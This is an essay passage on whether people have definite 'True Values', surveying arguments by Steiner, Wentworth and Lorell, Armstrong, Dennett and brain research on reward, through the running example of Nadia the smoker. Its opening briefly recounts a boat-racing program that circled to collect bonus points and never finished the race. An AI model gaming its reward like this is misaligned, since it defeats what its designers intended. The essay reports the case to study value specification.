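If there are no True Values, we need another way to say that a machine has got someone's values wrong. Some failures are easy to describe because people clearly don't get what they wanted. For example, OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program steered the boat in circles to collect the same three bonuses, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

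For harder cases, *Goodhart* lists three other kinds of failure. A machine might model people in ways they would reject, as Ben would be doing to Nadia if he told her that her wish to stop was just noise. It might settle disagreements between models in a way that people dislike. For example, if someone enjoys both dancing and the taste of sugar, the machine shouldn't keep him at home eating sugar for ever because sugar scores slightly higher. Finally, the machine might push the world into a state where describing people as having preferences no longer makes sense.

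Steiner thinks the idea of human preferences breaks down in strange situations where our models of people's values disagree. He thinks this is bad, and doesn't expect to find an indescribably wonderful world there. A commenter pointed out that the future is always different from the past, especially if machines invent new technologies, so sometimes every option will be strange. Steiner's rule is more useful for avoiding bizarre outcomes than for choosing among unfamiliar ones.

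The first two kinds of failure depend on what people would reject or dislike, which we have to infer by some method. If Ben infers by his method that Nadia wouldn't mind, he hasn't failed by his own standard. Steiner's account works only if enough reasonable methods lead to the same conclusions about what people object to, and they probably do in many cases.

### Hard to find, or not there

A commenter on Steiner's opening post thought the five choices show that it is hard to infer good values for a person, but not that no good values exist. He also thought that Goodhart's law doesn't depend on True Values, because chasing a substitute goes wrong even when there is a true goal, and we can hardly expect to do better when there isn't one.

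Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against the naive picture, which assumes that a person has a utility function and judges a machine by how well it does on that function. He wanted to know how we could talk about a machine's mistakes without assuming any such standard. The commenter was still confused that Steiner seemed to call the picture wrong while arguing only that it was too hard to use. Steiner said he needed to be clearer about what he was claiming.

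Even if we can't infer Nadia's values without making choices, it follows that she has no True Values only if nothing about her makes one set of choices correct. Steiner believes nothing does, but he can't conclude that from the difficulty of inference alone.

Scientists often make theory-laden inferences. Biologists long counted giraffes as one species, and some now count four, partly because they disagree about what makes a species, but nobody infers from this that giraffes aren't real. Disagreement about temperature was eventually resolved. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can differ by several degrees in between, and early instrument makers had no theory for deciding which was right. Physicists later defined a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid, which let them correct both.

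So a finding can depend on theory and still be about something real. But we can't tell from these examples whether values will turn out to be more like temperature or more like species. Psychologists may find a theory that corrects both Ana and Ben, as physicists did for the thermometers. Or they may keep using several methods for different purposes, as biologists do with species. In that case, there would be facts about Nadia but no single correct list of her values.

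Another commenter suggested that we could describe the problem without mentioning models, by saying that people have many preferences that sometimes conflict. For example, someone who dislikes killing and likes saving lives faces a conflict if he has to kill one person to save five. If that is all Steiner means, then Nadia's wish to stop smoking and her wish to smoke are both real, and all that is missing is a fact about which one outweighs the other.

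Steiner was happy with the rephrasing but thought it could mislead, since a thermostat can also be described in several ways without containing an agent for each description. He expected a good account of a person to involve something like ten thousand overlapping models, many of them just simple patterns, rather than a few dozen separate wishes. That may be right about most of the models, but it is hard to believe about Nadia's two wishes, because she feels both and they pull her in different directions on the same walk home.

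### A utility function among the atoms

In a discussion under *The Pointers Problem*, Steiner compared a person's values to a fraction that approximates pi. The number 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is closer to pi, and 355/113 is closer still. None of them is the true fraction, because the best choice depends on how much simplicity we are willing to give up for precision. He thought describing someone's values involved a similar compromise, but with an enormous number of things to trade off.

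The comparison seems to support Steiner's opponents, since all three fractions approximate the same number and we can say exactly how far off each one is. For his argument to work, pi has to stand for Nadia herself, with all her atoms and habits, and the fractions for different sets of values that we might use to summarise her. Those sets would then approximate the whole person rather than a hidden list of her values.

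Wentworth answered by imagining that he builds a robot and writes a utility function into it. If we look at the robot's atoms, its goals are no easier to see than a person's. If we describe it as a circuit, or look at the small control systems inside it, we may credit it with other goals. Yet it is clear what he means when he talks about the utility function he wrote into the robot. So even if we can interpret a physical system as wanting different things at different levels, we may still mean something definite by its values.

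Wentworth is right about this, and the function would be definite even if nobody remembered writing it. If an identical robot came together by accident, it would still contain a part that scores outcomes and a part that picks the action with the best score. If we changed the scores, it would pursue different things, and if we changed one of its small control systems, it would pursue the same things more clumsily. The way the robot works would make one description of its goals better than the others.

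However, Steiner had already suggested that people are not like the robot. A machine of the right kind could say that its values are whatever its program lists as its values, but a person can't point to such a list. She has to identify her values by how they affect what she does, which again means choosing how to describe her behaviour. Turchin draws much the same contrast between people and a program with a utility function. All three could therefore agree about the robot, and a better account of how Nadia's brain produces her choices would settle their argument about her. Ana and Ben would have much less freedom in describing her behaviour if her brain turned out to have a part that scores outcomes for everything she does, but they would keep most of that freedom if it turned out to have many partial systems that take turns.

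### How anyone could still be wrong about Nadia

In a later discussion, Steiner used himself to show how hard it is to say what a person's goal is. Is his goal to survive? He drives, which is risky, and he has moved to a new city and made new friends knowing that this would in some sense turn him into a different person. We could say he wants to survive but is irrational about driving because he has no feel for the statistics, or that he is fairly rational and wants something more complicated than survival.

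One critic replied that there still seems to be a fact about what each of us wants overall, even if it is hard to predict. Without such a fact, the critic said, there would be no fact about whether a machine shared our goals, and so no problem of getting it to share them. Steiner answered that this impression was weak evidence, especially as behaviour doesn't single out one account of a person's goals and rationality. He referred the critic to the sequence for the rest of his answer. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Who isn't a paperclipper?* (2024), an essay about whether people's values would differ greatly from one another after long reflection, he said that he still endorsed the sequence.

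Steiner's example shows that we can interpret one man in two ways, but it doesn't answer the objection that without a fact nobody could misjudge him. *Goodhart* gives a partial answer. In it, Steiner says that a machine should try to land "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us", rather than hit the tiny target of our True Values. The blob has fuzzy edges, but some interpretations still fall outside it. If someone said that Nadia cared only about the pigeons in Trafalgar Square, he would be wrong by Ana's method, by Ben's, and by any other that we would take seriously.

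We can therefore call a claim about Nadia true if every reasonable method supports it, false if every reasonable method rejects it, and unsettled otherwise. Some philosophers treat vague words such as "bald" in a similar way. It is true that Nadia values her colleagues' company and that she would rather not get lung disease. Whether she values her health more than smoking may be unsettled, because Ana and Ben disagree about it. People will also disagree about which methods are reasonable, just as they disagree about who is bald, but this doesn't mean that there are no clear cases.

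Turchin and Steiner are right that values aren't separate objects that we could find without deciding how to look. They also give good reason not to assume that the facts about a person determine one complete and exact set of values. They haven't shown that this is impossible, since a better understanding of the brain might still favour one set. Their arguments leave many ordinary claims about what people value just as true as before.

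## Values as patterns or as a consistent fiction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. A ship's centre of gravity isn't an object someone could find in the hull, but an engineer who puts it in the wrong place may sink the ship. One critic objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another objected that they are perfectly real. In *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), Dennett tried to explain what makes such things worth taking seriously. He contrasted them with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is as well defined as a centre of gravity but doesn't help predict anything.

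If Nadia's values are like a centre of gravity, her sister can be right about what she values even if Turchin and Steiner are right that there is no list of values in Nadia's head.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett proposed that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He illustrated this with printed pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white, which made five black bars, and a random process then changed some of the dots. We could send someone such a picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the bars and listing only the dots that break the pattern. If few dots do, the second message is much shorter, so the picture contains a real pattern.

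The same test works for preferences. Suppose we offer Nadia 100 choices, each between two of five foods, and want to send a record of her choices to someone who already knows which pairs we offered. Listing each choice takes 100 bits. If she mostly follows a ranking, we can send the ranking and the exceptions instead. Picking out one of N possibilities takes log₂N bits, so the calculations are as follows.

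| Part of the message | Possibilities | Bits with 5 exceptions | Bits with 40 exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking | 5! = 120 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| How many exceptions | 101 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Which choices they are | 100 choose 5, or 100 choose 40 | 26.2 | 93.5 |
| Total | | about 40 | about 107 |

With 5 exceptions, the ranking saves about 60 bits, so it is a real pattern in Nadia's choices. The saving disappears between 31 and 32 exceptions, so with 40 there is none. If she chose by tossing a coin, her choices would match any particular ranking about half the time, and the best-fitting one somewhat more often. So 40 exceptions is not far from what we would expect of someone with no ranking.

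Giving Nadia's exact list of choices a short name would be cheating, because our code would need a name for every possible list. There are 2¹⁰⁰ lists, so most of the names would be as long as the lists. The contented smoker account is a similar cheat, because it is no shorter than the description of Nadia's behaviour that we copied into it. But the test can't rule out a good account of her with its signs reversed, so we still have to assume that values draw people towards things.

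### Two good descriptions of one person

We take what Dennett calls the intentional stance when we treat something as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what makes sense given them. If someone throws a brick at Nadia, we can predict that she will duck. We would never manage this by tracing the light from the brick to her eye and the signals along her nerves.

Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off, to show how much calculation this can save. At every step, a square with exactly three neighbours on comes on, one with exactly two stays as it is, and any other goes off. In principle, an arrangement of some ten trillion squares could play chess. Someone who knew only the rule could predict every square perfectly, given enough time to calculate. If she realised that the squares were playing chess, she could guess the next move in her head,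 though she would sometimes be wrong. She would say that the arrangement wanted to protect its queen, and she would be describing a real pattern, although the rule doesn't mention queens or wanting.

Two people can find different patterns in the same person. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who have rival interpretations of a woman named Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones doesn't. Even if Brown is right, Dennett says, Jones can count this among the errors he allowed for, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Both might predict her well in the long run, and no deeper fact would make one interpretation the correct one. An interpretation can still fail, for example when its defender has to invent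 one far-fetched excuse after another.

Dennett therefore agrees with Steiner that there need not be one correct account of a person, but he thinks a good account describes something real. He treats the choice between a simple pattern with many exceptions and a complicated one with few as a practical matter. He may give up on choosing too early, because we can compare accounts by counting the bits for both the pattern and the exceptions, as we did earlier. If the sister's ranking of Nadia's foods left 5 exceptions and the friend's left 8, the sister's message would take 40 bits and the friend's 51, which is a good reason to say the sister describes the choices better.

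We can compare lengths like this only if we agree on what we are describing. Ana and Ben wouldn't agree, because Ana relies more on what Nadia says and Ben on what she buys. Wentworth and Lorell propose using something else.

### Reward signals as a screen

Facts about the outside world don't seem to determine what anyone should want, so it is unclear what evidence people could have about their own values. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the evidence is the brain's reward signals, which the brain uses to reason about the person's values much as it reasons about anything else.

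In their example, a man eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that he values them. Then he hears that they are ant larvae, imagines them squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. When someone tells him they are healthy, he raises the estimate without any new signal, because he already believes he values health. Finally, he reflects that he has an automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth, so his disgust is weak evidence about his values.

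Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose he would feel disgust if he didn't value escamoles, or if he had a built-in aversion to insects, and not otherwise. Beforehand, he gives the first a probability of 0.3 and the second, independently, 0.2. Once he feels the disgust, the probability that he doesn't value escamoles rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68.

If he then becomes certain that he has the aversion, it falls back to 0.3. But the calculation assumes that the aversion isn't itself one of his values. His love for his children may be partly built in too, and he wouldn't want to explain that away.

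So far, the man has beliefs about his values, but those values might not exist. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare him to someone watching a video of a strange object that exists only on the screen. She can discover a scratch on the object, predict that it will still be there in a minute, and turn out to be wrong. They say that the object is "a thing" to the extent that we can describe the images more briefly as views of one object, which is very close to Dennett's test. Likewise, they say that values are real to exactly the extent that we can describe a person's reward signals more briefly as the products of one consistent valuation. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* argues that people learn about their surroundings by extracting real patterns from what they sense. In Wentworth and Lorell's account, people learn about themselves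 in the same way.

On this view, Nadia can be wrong about her values, because her best guess may not be the valuation that fits her signals best. Some questions about her values may also have no answer, as with any fictional character. The Harry Potter books, for example, don't settle Harry's blood type. Similarly, Nadia's signals may show that she values both her health and her ten minutes on the office steps without settling which she values more.

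### Change, error or interference

The comparison with a screen also helps to distinguish three cases that are easy to confuse in ordinary life. If the early images show one object and the later images show another, the object has changed. If the viewer notices a feathery patch and then finds it in the earlier images too, she has learned something about an object that stayed the same. If half the screen turns blue, she should conclude that the television is faulty, because televisions often fail that way.

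Wentworth and Lorell give ageing and pregnancy as examples of changes in values, because the body then produces different signals over a long period. Their example of learning is someone who thinks he values power, gets a chance to gain it by stepping on other people, and feels much more squeamish than he expected. He realises he would have felt this way all along. They compare a drug rush to the blue half-screen.

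We can apply this to Nadia, who said after a month without cigarettes that she had only wanted an excuse to leave the office. If cigarettes at home never gave her much pleasure, even when she smoked most, she had been wrong about her values. If she used to enjoy them at home and no longer does, her values changed. We can now decide between these explanations, which we couldn't do earlier, as long as she remembers her evenings accurately.

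The test for interference is less convincing. Pregnancy alters the signals through hormones, and a drug alters them through other chemicals, but Wentworth and Lorell call the first a change in values and the second a fault. The difference can't just be that the effects of pregnancy last longer, because some people are addicted for decades. One commenter described a child whose friends have a puritan work ethic, and who comes to feel good when he does dutiful work. With different parents, he might have got that feeling from solving puzzles. It's hard to say whether his friends shaped his values or tampered with his signals.

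In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes explains the drug case differently. Some people say that a drug is awesome and they want more of it, while others say that it has hacked their reward system. Byrnes thinks the difference lies in how people feel about the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. If the drug seems good to someone but the thought of pursuing it seems bad, they describe the urge as an intrusion. The thought may seem bad only because of what other people think. Byrnes also describes someone whose allergy pill makes him more and more tired, until he stops caring about his work and his New Year's resolutions and decides to go to bed. We could say that the pill is distorting his signals, but by then he regards the desires it gives him as his own.

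The reply was that this is mostly compatible with the post. Taking a drug and being someone who takes it can produce different reward signals, so a person can value them differently. Nadia could then value nicotine and also value not being a smoker. But to call the pull of nicotine a fault, she would also need to know how her reward signals are supposed to work, as the viewer knows how televisions are supposed to work.

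### If the flock has no order

Wentworth and Lorell accept that their main claim could be false. They say that if no consistent valuation gives a short description of a person's reward signals, the sceptic is right to doubt that she has values.

Wentworth later illustrated this kind of dependence with the example of a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. His wish makes sense only if the flock has such an order, meaning that if one hen pecks a second and the second pecks a third, the first also pecks the third. A few exceptions wouldn't matter, but if many of the hens peck one another in circles, there is no third place for her to occupy.

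If chance decided which hen in each pair pecked the other, the odds against ten hens forming a perfect pecking order would be about ten million to one. Ten hens make 45 pairs, so the pecking could go 2⁴⁵ ways, and only 10!, or about 3.6 million, of these put the hens in a single line. A pecking order also passes Dennett's test, since we can state it in 22 bits instead of 45. Wentworth notes that people understood pecking orders for centuries before researchers measured them, and he thinks our intuitions about values may be similarly ahead of the science. He may be right, but people can't observe one another's reward signals the way they could observe hens pecking.

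A farmer whose hens have no pecking order could try to give them one. He could also ask why he wanted the new hen to be third, perhaps so that the others wouldn't bully her, and find another way to protect her. Nadia's sister has the same options. She could help Nadia become more consistent, though that would create a fact about what Nadia values most rather than discover one. Or she could remember that she only asked because she wanted Nadia to be well, and look for another way to help her.

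### Three ways of being real

Byrnes also asked in what sense values would be real. An idea might correspond to something made of atoms, as Nadia's idea of her front door does, or to something in another realm, such as mathematics or the world of the Harry Potter books. Or it might only help her predict what she is about to see, hear or feel. He thought *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* argued only for the third sense, though the comparison with Harry suggested the second and the word "real" suggested the first.

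The reply used the temperature of a gas as an example. In a simple model, the temperature determines how widely the molecules' velocities vary, so we can estimate it by measuring those velocities. With n measurements, the typical error is about √(2/n) of the temperature, or 10 percent for 200 measurements and 0.1 percent for two million. Even after measuring every molecule, we would be slightly unsure of the temperature, and the model contains nothing else to measure. Yet we can imagine a program that stores an exact temperature and uses it to generate the velocities. So anything that helps with prediction in this way can also count as a fact about an imagined world.

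That answers Byrnes, but it makes the second sense very easy to satisfy. One program could store a temperature of 300 kelvin and another 300.1, and both could plausibly have produced the same gas. With two million measurements, the difference hardly matters. But two imagined Nadias who fit the same reward signals might differ much more, since one might value smoking and the other only the company. In a related discussion, Wentworth allowed that two people with similar signals could disagree about their values because they started from different assumptions, and that more data might not settle it. How much this matters depends on whether Nadia's signals are more like 200 measurements or two million, which we don't know.

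### Rats that come to like salt

Another commenter objected that the theory equates value with reward, and gave salt-starved rats as a counterexample. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes recordings of dopamine cells in rats tasting salty water. Normally the rats licked less and the cells' activity fell below its resting level. After the researchers depleted their sodium, the rats licked vigorously and the activity peaked higher than it had for sugar. The signal for salt had gone from bad to good, but the commenter thought it more illuminating to say that the rats had always valued homeostasis, a stable internal balance.

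A single rule can indeed cover both reactions. Suppose a rat's discomfort is half the square of its salt deficit. If the deficit is m and the rat drinks r units of salt, its discomfort falls by

m²/2 − (m − r)²/2 = mr − r²/2.

For a drink of 2 units, that is −2 when the rat has no deficit and 8 when the deficit is 5. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also uses a simple utility function to model how the same salt can repel or attract. But homeostasis doesn't fully explain what rats like. In one of Kent Berridge's experiments, salt-starved rats liked a very salty solution less than a moderately salty one, although the saltier one would have restored their balance faster.

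The reply to the commenter was that a rat's values have changed only if we can describe its signals more briefly with two valuations than with one. If the single valuation "keep salt steady" gives the shorter description, the rat valued steady salt all along.

Suppose a rat tastes salt 100 times, and stating the rule about homeostasis takes 20 extra bits. If the rat's reaction switches once, saying when takes only 6.6 bits, so the shorter description is that its values changed. If its reaction switches ten times, saying when takes about 44 bits, and the rule is shorter. Whether the rat's values changed on Monday would then depend on what happened to it later in the month. That would be fine if the later signals were only evidence about the rat's values, but Wentworth and Lorell say that those values exist exactly to the extent that the signals compress. They could avoid the problem by also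 counting the signals that the rat would have received in other circumstances.

Rats can also change what they pursue before any new signal arrives. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, discusses work by Mike Robinson and Berridge on rats that had never been short of salt. The rats learned that a lever meant a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they avoided it. When the researchers deprived them of salt, the rats went to the lever at once, before tasting the salt again. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* reports a similar result for places. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another. Later, the rats that were short of sodium preferred the salt compartment, and the others preferred the water compartment. When the experimenters reversed which rats were short of sodium, the preferences also reversed.

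In the simple model of the mouse and the cheese, an animal's expectations come only from past rewards. On this model, the rats should have avoided the lever until they tasted salt again and liked it, because the lever had always meant something nasty. Wentworth and Lorell's theory can handle this better than the simple model, because their escamole eater also revised his estimate without a new signal. But he did so by reasoning about health, and it is less clear how the rats did.

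### Values that outlast or escape the signals

The commenters gave another argument against tying values to rewards. If you lost all your reward signals, so that nothing excited or disgusted you, and someone gave you a device for programming new ones, you would probably try to recreate your pleasure in solving problems and your disgust at eating bugs. Your values would then determine your reward signals.

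The reply compared this to a messaging app that stores its users' messages in a database and keeps copies in a faster but less reliable store. If the engineers lose the database, they can rebuild it from the copies, but in normal operation the database is still the authority. The comparison describes normal operation well, but a mother who had lost her reward signals would surely still value her children, and she could be right or wrong about how much. If her values are a pattern in her signals, they must now be a pattern in her past signals, which makes them a fact about her history more than about her as she is now.

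Aronowitz gives another reason to doubt that reward signals contain everything about a person's values. A reward signal has a size and a time but doesn't identify its cause. If Masha enjoys cooking fish and noodles for her sister, the signal alone doesn't show whether she values the food or her sister's happiness. What she learns depends on how she already divides up the evening, and Aronowitz argues that such divisions are part of what people value.

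Aronowitz illustrates this with three machines in a hedge maze. One trims the hedges, one finds its way out, and one clears obstacles from the paths. The trimmer has to represent the height of the hedges, the navigator needs only a floor plan, and the clearer has to represent how heavy the obstacles are. So we could guess each machine's job from what it represents, without seeing its rewards. An engineer would choose these representations to suit the job, but people get theirs partly from other sources, such as their language. Aronowitz cites a study by Gerwien and von Stutterheim in which French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when something changed direction. French, unlike German, tends to use a new verb at that point.

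Wentworth and Lorell could answer that a person's concepts are part of the model she uses to compress her signals. That seems right, but then two people with identical signals and different concepts might have different values, and we couldn't infer either person's values from the signals alone.

### What brain research finds

Since the early 1990s, Berridge has argued that reward includes at least two processes, "wanting", which makes an animal pursue something, and "liking", which is the pleasure of getting it. Wanting depends heavily on dopamine. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains will starve beside a bowl of food, but they still lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues. The evidence for this separation is strong, and much of it comes from experiments that changed the brain rather than only recording from it.

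Both processes vary with the state of the body. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes how food becomes more pleasant when we are hungry, and coolness when we are hot. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, wanting depends on the animal's present state as well as on what it has learned, so a drug such as amphetamine can increase the wanting triggered by a cue for sugar. If Nadia's craving grows over the years while her enjoyment fades, she will have two sets of signals that suggest different values. Wentworth and Lorell would need to say which set is the screen, or find one valuation that explains both.

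Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) explains values without assuming that a person has a single valuation. A baby who happens to drink some juice gets a reward signal, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. Over time, these grow into a "shard", a set of habits and plans that becomes active when juice is near and steers the child towards it. Other shards form around friends, praise and so on, and what the person does is a compromise among them. The child ends up wanting juice rather than the reward signal, which helps to explain why most people don't try heroin just because it would be rewarding. The theory also explains why someone might rescue a drowning child in front of him and ignore one far away. But Pope and Turner argue mainly from general assumptions about how brains learn, and nobody has identified a shard in a human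 brain.

Beren Millidge, in *The Computational Anatomy of Human Values* (2023), argues that values such as justice and freedom are mostly linguistic concepts. People learn these concepts from their culture as webs of association, which become linked to good or bad feelings and to behaviour. In support of this, language models can learn a great deal about what people value from text alone, and societies that talk about different values often teach their children different ones. But a person can learn what "honour" means without caring about it. A critic also pointed out that people can value what a word means in one sense and not in another, and that some people struggle to put their values into words at all. Millidge's account fits values like justice much better than it fits Nadia's love of swimming.

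None of this research has found one consistent valuation for a whole person. The closest result is the common scale for juices in monkeys' brains. Wentworth can fairly reply that a gas has a temperature even though no molecule does, and that several mechanisms could likewise produce signals that together fit a single valuation. To check this, someone would have to record a person's reward signals through many ordinary days and see whether one valuation, plus a list of its exceptions, took less space to write down than the signals themselves. We would also need to agree on which signals to record, and Berridge's experiments on rats suggest this will be difficult.

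## Learning how people model one another's values

Nadia's sister has firm views about what Nadia values. She somehow forms them from what she sees and hears, without measuring a reward signal, and so do Nadia's friend, her colleagues and Nadia herself. Someone who doubts that we will ever find Nadia's values could instead study how these people reach their conclusions.

A researcher can study what Nadia's sister would say Nadia values, given certain evidence, without assuming that Nadia actually values anything. Studying Nadia's values directly would require that assumption, but here he only needs to assume that her sister would give some answer. Similarly, linguists can work out which sentences English speakers will accept, and can get it wrong, without supposing that correct English exists apart from its speakers. The researcher could also be wrong about the sister, perhaps by predicting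 that she will attribute Nadia's long walks home to a love of exercise when she would explain them differently. He would have plenty of data, since novels, gossip and letters to advice columns are full of people explaining what other people want.

Steiner's post *Humans aren't agents* gives a reason for this change of target. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the house is cold, so we might say it wants the whole house warm. If someone blocks the upstairs vents, the thermostat does nothing about them, and it now behaves as if it only wanted the downstairs warm. Steiner thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these it really wants, and he thinks the same is true of people. Among wild plants and animals, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables, but when there are Doritos around, he eats those. We can describe him as wanting nutritious food or tasty food, and neither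 is the one true description. So a machine can't just assume that people are agents and work out what they want. It may have to learn from people how they describe one another.

### A shared way of reading people

Armstrong came to a similar idea from his theorem with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't determine what someone values. *Is my result wrong?* considers the objection that people seem to work out each other's values from behaviour all the time. One person watches another, estimates what she wants and predicts what she will do next, and she often agrees that the estimate was right. People also agree about which behaviour is a mistake. *Normative assumptions* points out that almost everyone thinks being swayed by an irrelevant number is a bias rather than something people value.

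Armstrong's explanation is that people have roughly the same "empathy module", by which he means whatever machinery in the mind turns someone's behaviour into an estimate of her preferences. Write E for this module and h for the record of Nadia's behaviour that other people can see. Nadia also has access to her own private thoughts, so her record is a fuller one, h⁺. Then

E_sister(h) ≈ E_friend(h) ≈ E_Nadia(h⁺).

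He expects the three results to be close because there was no evolutionary reason for people to have different machinery from one another, or for each person to have one set for judging themselves and another for judging other people. He also thinks the machinery for predicting behaviour evolved together with the empathy module, which would explain why the predictions tend to be good.

*Humans interpreting humans* gives examples of this agreement. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, he is probably angry with you. Drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Someone who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Most people accept these judgements, including the people they describe. The post therefore proposes an extra assumption, that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is evidence of what they actually are. If we accept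 this, we have evidence about Nadia's planner as well as her behaviour, so the theorem no longer stops us from inferring her preferences.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) says that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation we choose and not a fact about the world. It feels like a fact because we all choose the same interpretation without trying. Similarly, "Thor is angry" seems a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism only because we already have the ability to understand anger. For a machine without that ability, the Thor explanation would be much more complicated. Such a machine could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks it would not be wrong.

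A commenter under *Is my result wrong?* compared values to the files on a computer. Someone who simulated every particle in the computer would never need to mention files, but files are very useful for predicting roughly what the computer will do. The commenter added that changing a few words in Armstrong's proof would let us prove that computers don't have files. This seems a fair reply to the claim that preferences are only a stance, because files exist even though we need assumptions to get from electric charges to files. The reply matters less for the proposal to learn the shared model, which works equally well whether the assumption is true or merely universal.

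### From an action to a goal

Psychologists have a theory of how people might get from behaviour to goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, suggest that an observer has a model of how someone with a particular goal would act, and runs it backwards using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal).

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the action. The observer gets P(action | goal) by assuming Boltzmann rationality, which here means that people usually, but not always, take the easiest way to what they want.

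Suppose a colleague sees Nadia leave the office at lunchtime. Nadia may be going to the shop for cigarettes or to the pharmacy for nicotine patches, and her route depends on which door she uses.

| Door | Walk to the shop | Walk to the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Side | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |

From experience, he gives the shop a probability of 0.8 and the pharmacy 0.2. He also assumes that the chance of her choosing a door is proportional to e raised to minus the number of minutes. If she is going to the shop, the chance that she uses the side door is

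e⁻⁴ / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.12,

and if she is going to the pharmacy, it is

e⁻³ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻³) = 0.73.

She uses the side door. The probability that she is going to the pharmacy is now

(0.73 × 0.2) / (0.73 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.8) = 0.6,

three times what it was before she chose a door.

The theorem still applies to the colleague. If he had thought Nadia tends to take the longer way to whatever she wants, the same choice of door would have lowered his probability that she was going to the pharmacy to 0.07. He never considers this possibility because his model of people rules it out. We could find out what else the model rules out by studying how he interprets people.

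Baker and colleagues tested the theory by showing 16 people animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes, each with three possible goals. The animation stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes a wall had a gap in it. When an alien went round the wall, people thought it was probably not heading for a goal it could have reached faster through the gap. If it later turned towards that goal, they quickly changed their minds.

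A model in which goals usually persist but sometimes change had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model in which each alien had one fixed goal. In a second experiment, also with 16 people, participants saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been earlier in it. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model.

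These numbers are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, because the crude rule that an alien wants whatever it last moved towards did nearly as well, scoring 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second. Better evidence comes from a few cases in which the last step pointed equally towards two goals. By that rule, the two goals were about equally likely, but people remembered that the alien had gone round the wall and thought one goal nearly twice as likely as the other. So people seem to reason about whole plans, at least when the plan is a path through a maze.

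### What things cost

People also judge how much someone wants a thing, which requires knowing what she must do or give up to get it. *The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that even young children expect others to choose whatever gives the largest reward after subtracting these costs. The theory describes how people think others decide, so it can be right even though people often don't decide this way. The Allais choices are no objection to it, because someone can violate the axioms of utility theory and still use a rough version of that theory to understand her friends.

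In one experiment, a puppet took crackers when crackers and cookies were equally close, but took cookies when the cookies were closer. Five-year-olds concluded that it preferred crackers. In another, the cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and two puppets each took cookies. The children knew that one puppet preferred crackers and that the other liked both the same. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, they chose the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. Even two-year-olds take difficulty into account. When two puppets refused to help someone start a musical toy, the children thought the puppet that had found the toy difficult was nicer than the one that had found it easy.

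This helps explain why Nadia's sister and her friend can reason in the same way and still disagree. The sister thinks it is very hard to stop smoking, so she infers little about Nadia's wishes from her failures to stop. The friend thinks stopping is fairly easy for anyone who wants to, so he or she takes the same failures as a sign that Nadia doesn't want to. Neither can directly observe how hard it is for Nadia. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues warn that people may wrongly assume others find things as hard as they do, or forget that someone might have meant well but planned badly. They also set habits aside, so their theory covers only part of what a smoker does.

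### Preferences that help us predict

In the second post of his sequence, Steiner asks how we can be so sure about some of the things people want, such as that dolphin trainers want a clean pool. He answers that we model people as having values about some small part of the world, and that these models work. He calls a preference "competent" if we can use it to predict what someone does in a wide range of situations. Suppose he says he prefers two bananas to one. The preference is competent if treating him as a lover of bananas explains his behaviour whenever fruit is on offer, but not if his answer depends on how we word the question or which arguments he heard first. He could competently prefer two bananas even if he had only ever had one at a time, as long as the preference explained how he reacted to getting just one.

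Steiner suggests scoring a model of a person by how many bits it saves in predicting that person, minus the bits needed to describe the model. This is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern. But the model that predicts someone best might not mention preferences at all, so Steiner thinks we have to restrict the search to models that treat people as agents, and he doesn't know how to define those. He also thinks we need common sense about what people are able to do. Nothing in physics prevents his hands from making the movements that would cure cancer, but his failure to make them doesn't show that he wants people to have cancer.

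People's most predictable preferences aren't always their most important ones. Nadia is perfectly consistent about how she takes her tea but quite muddled about what she owes her father, which matters to her far more. There may also be things people can't judge at all, such as a plan too complicated for anyone to follow. People would have no competent preference against such a plan, even if it were terrible.

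### Relatives who have to decide

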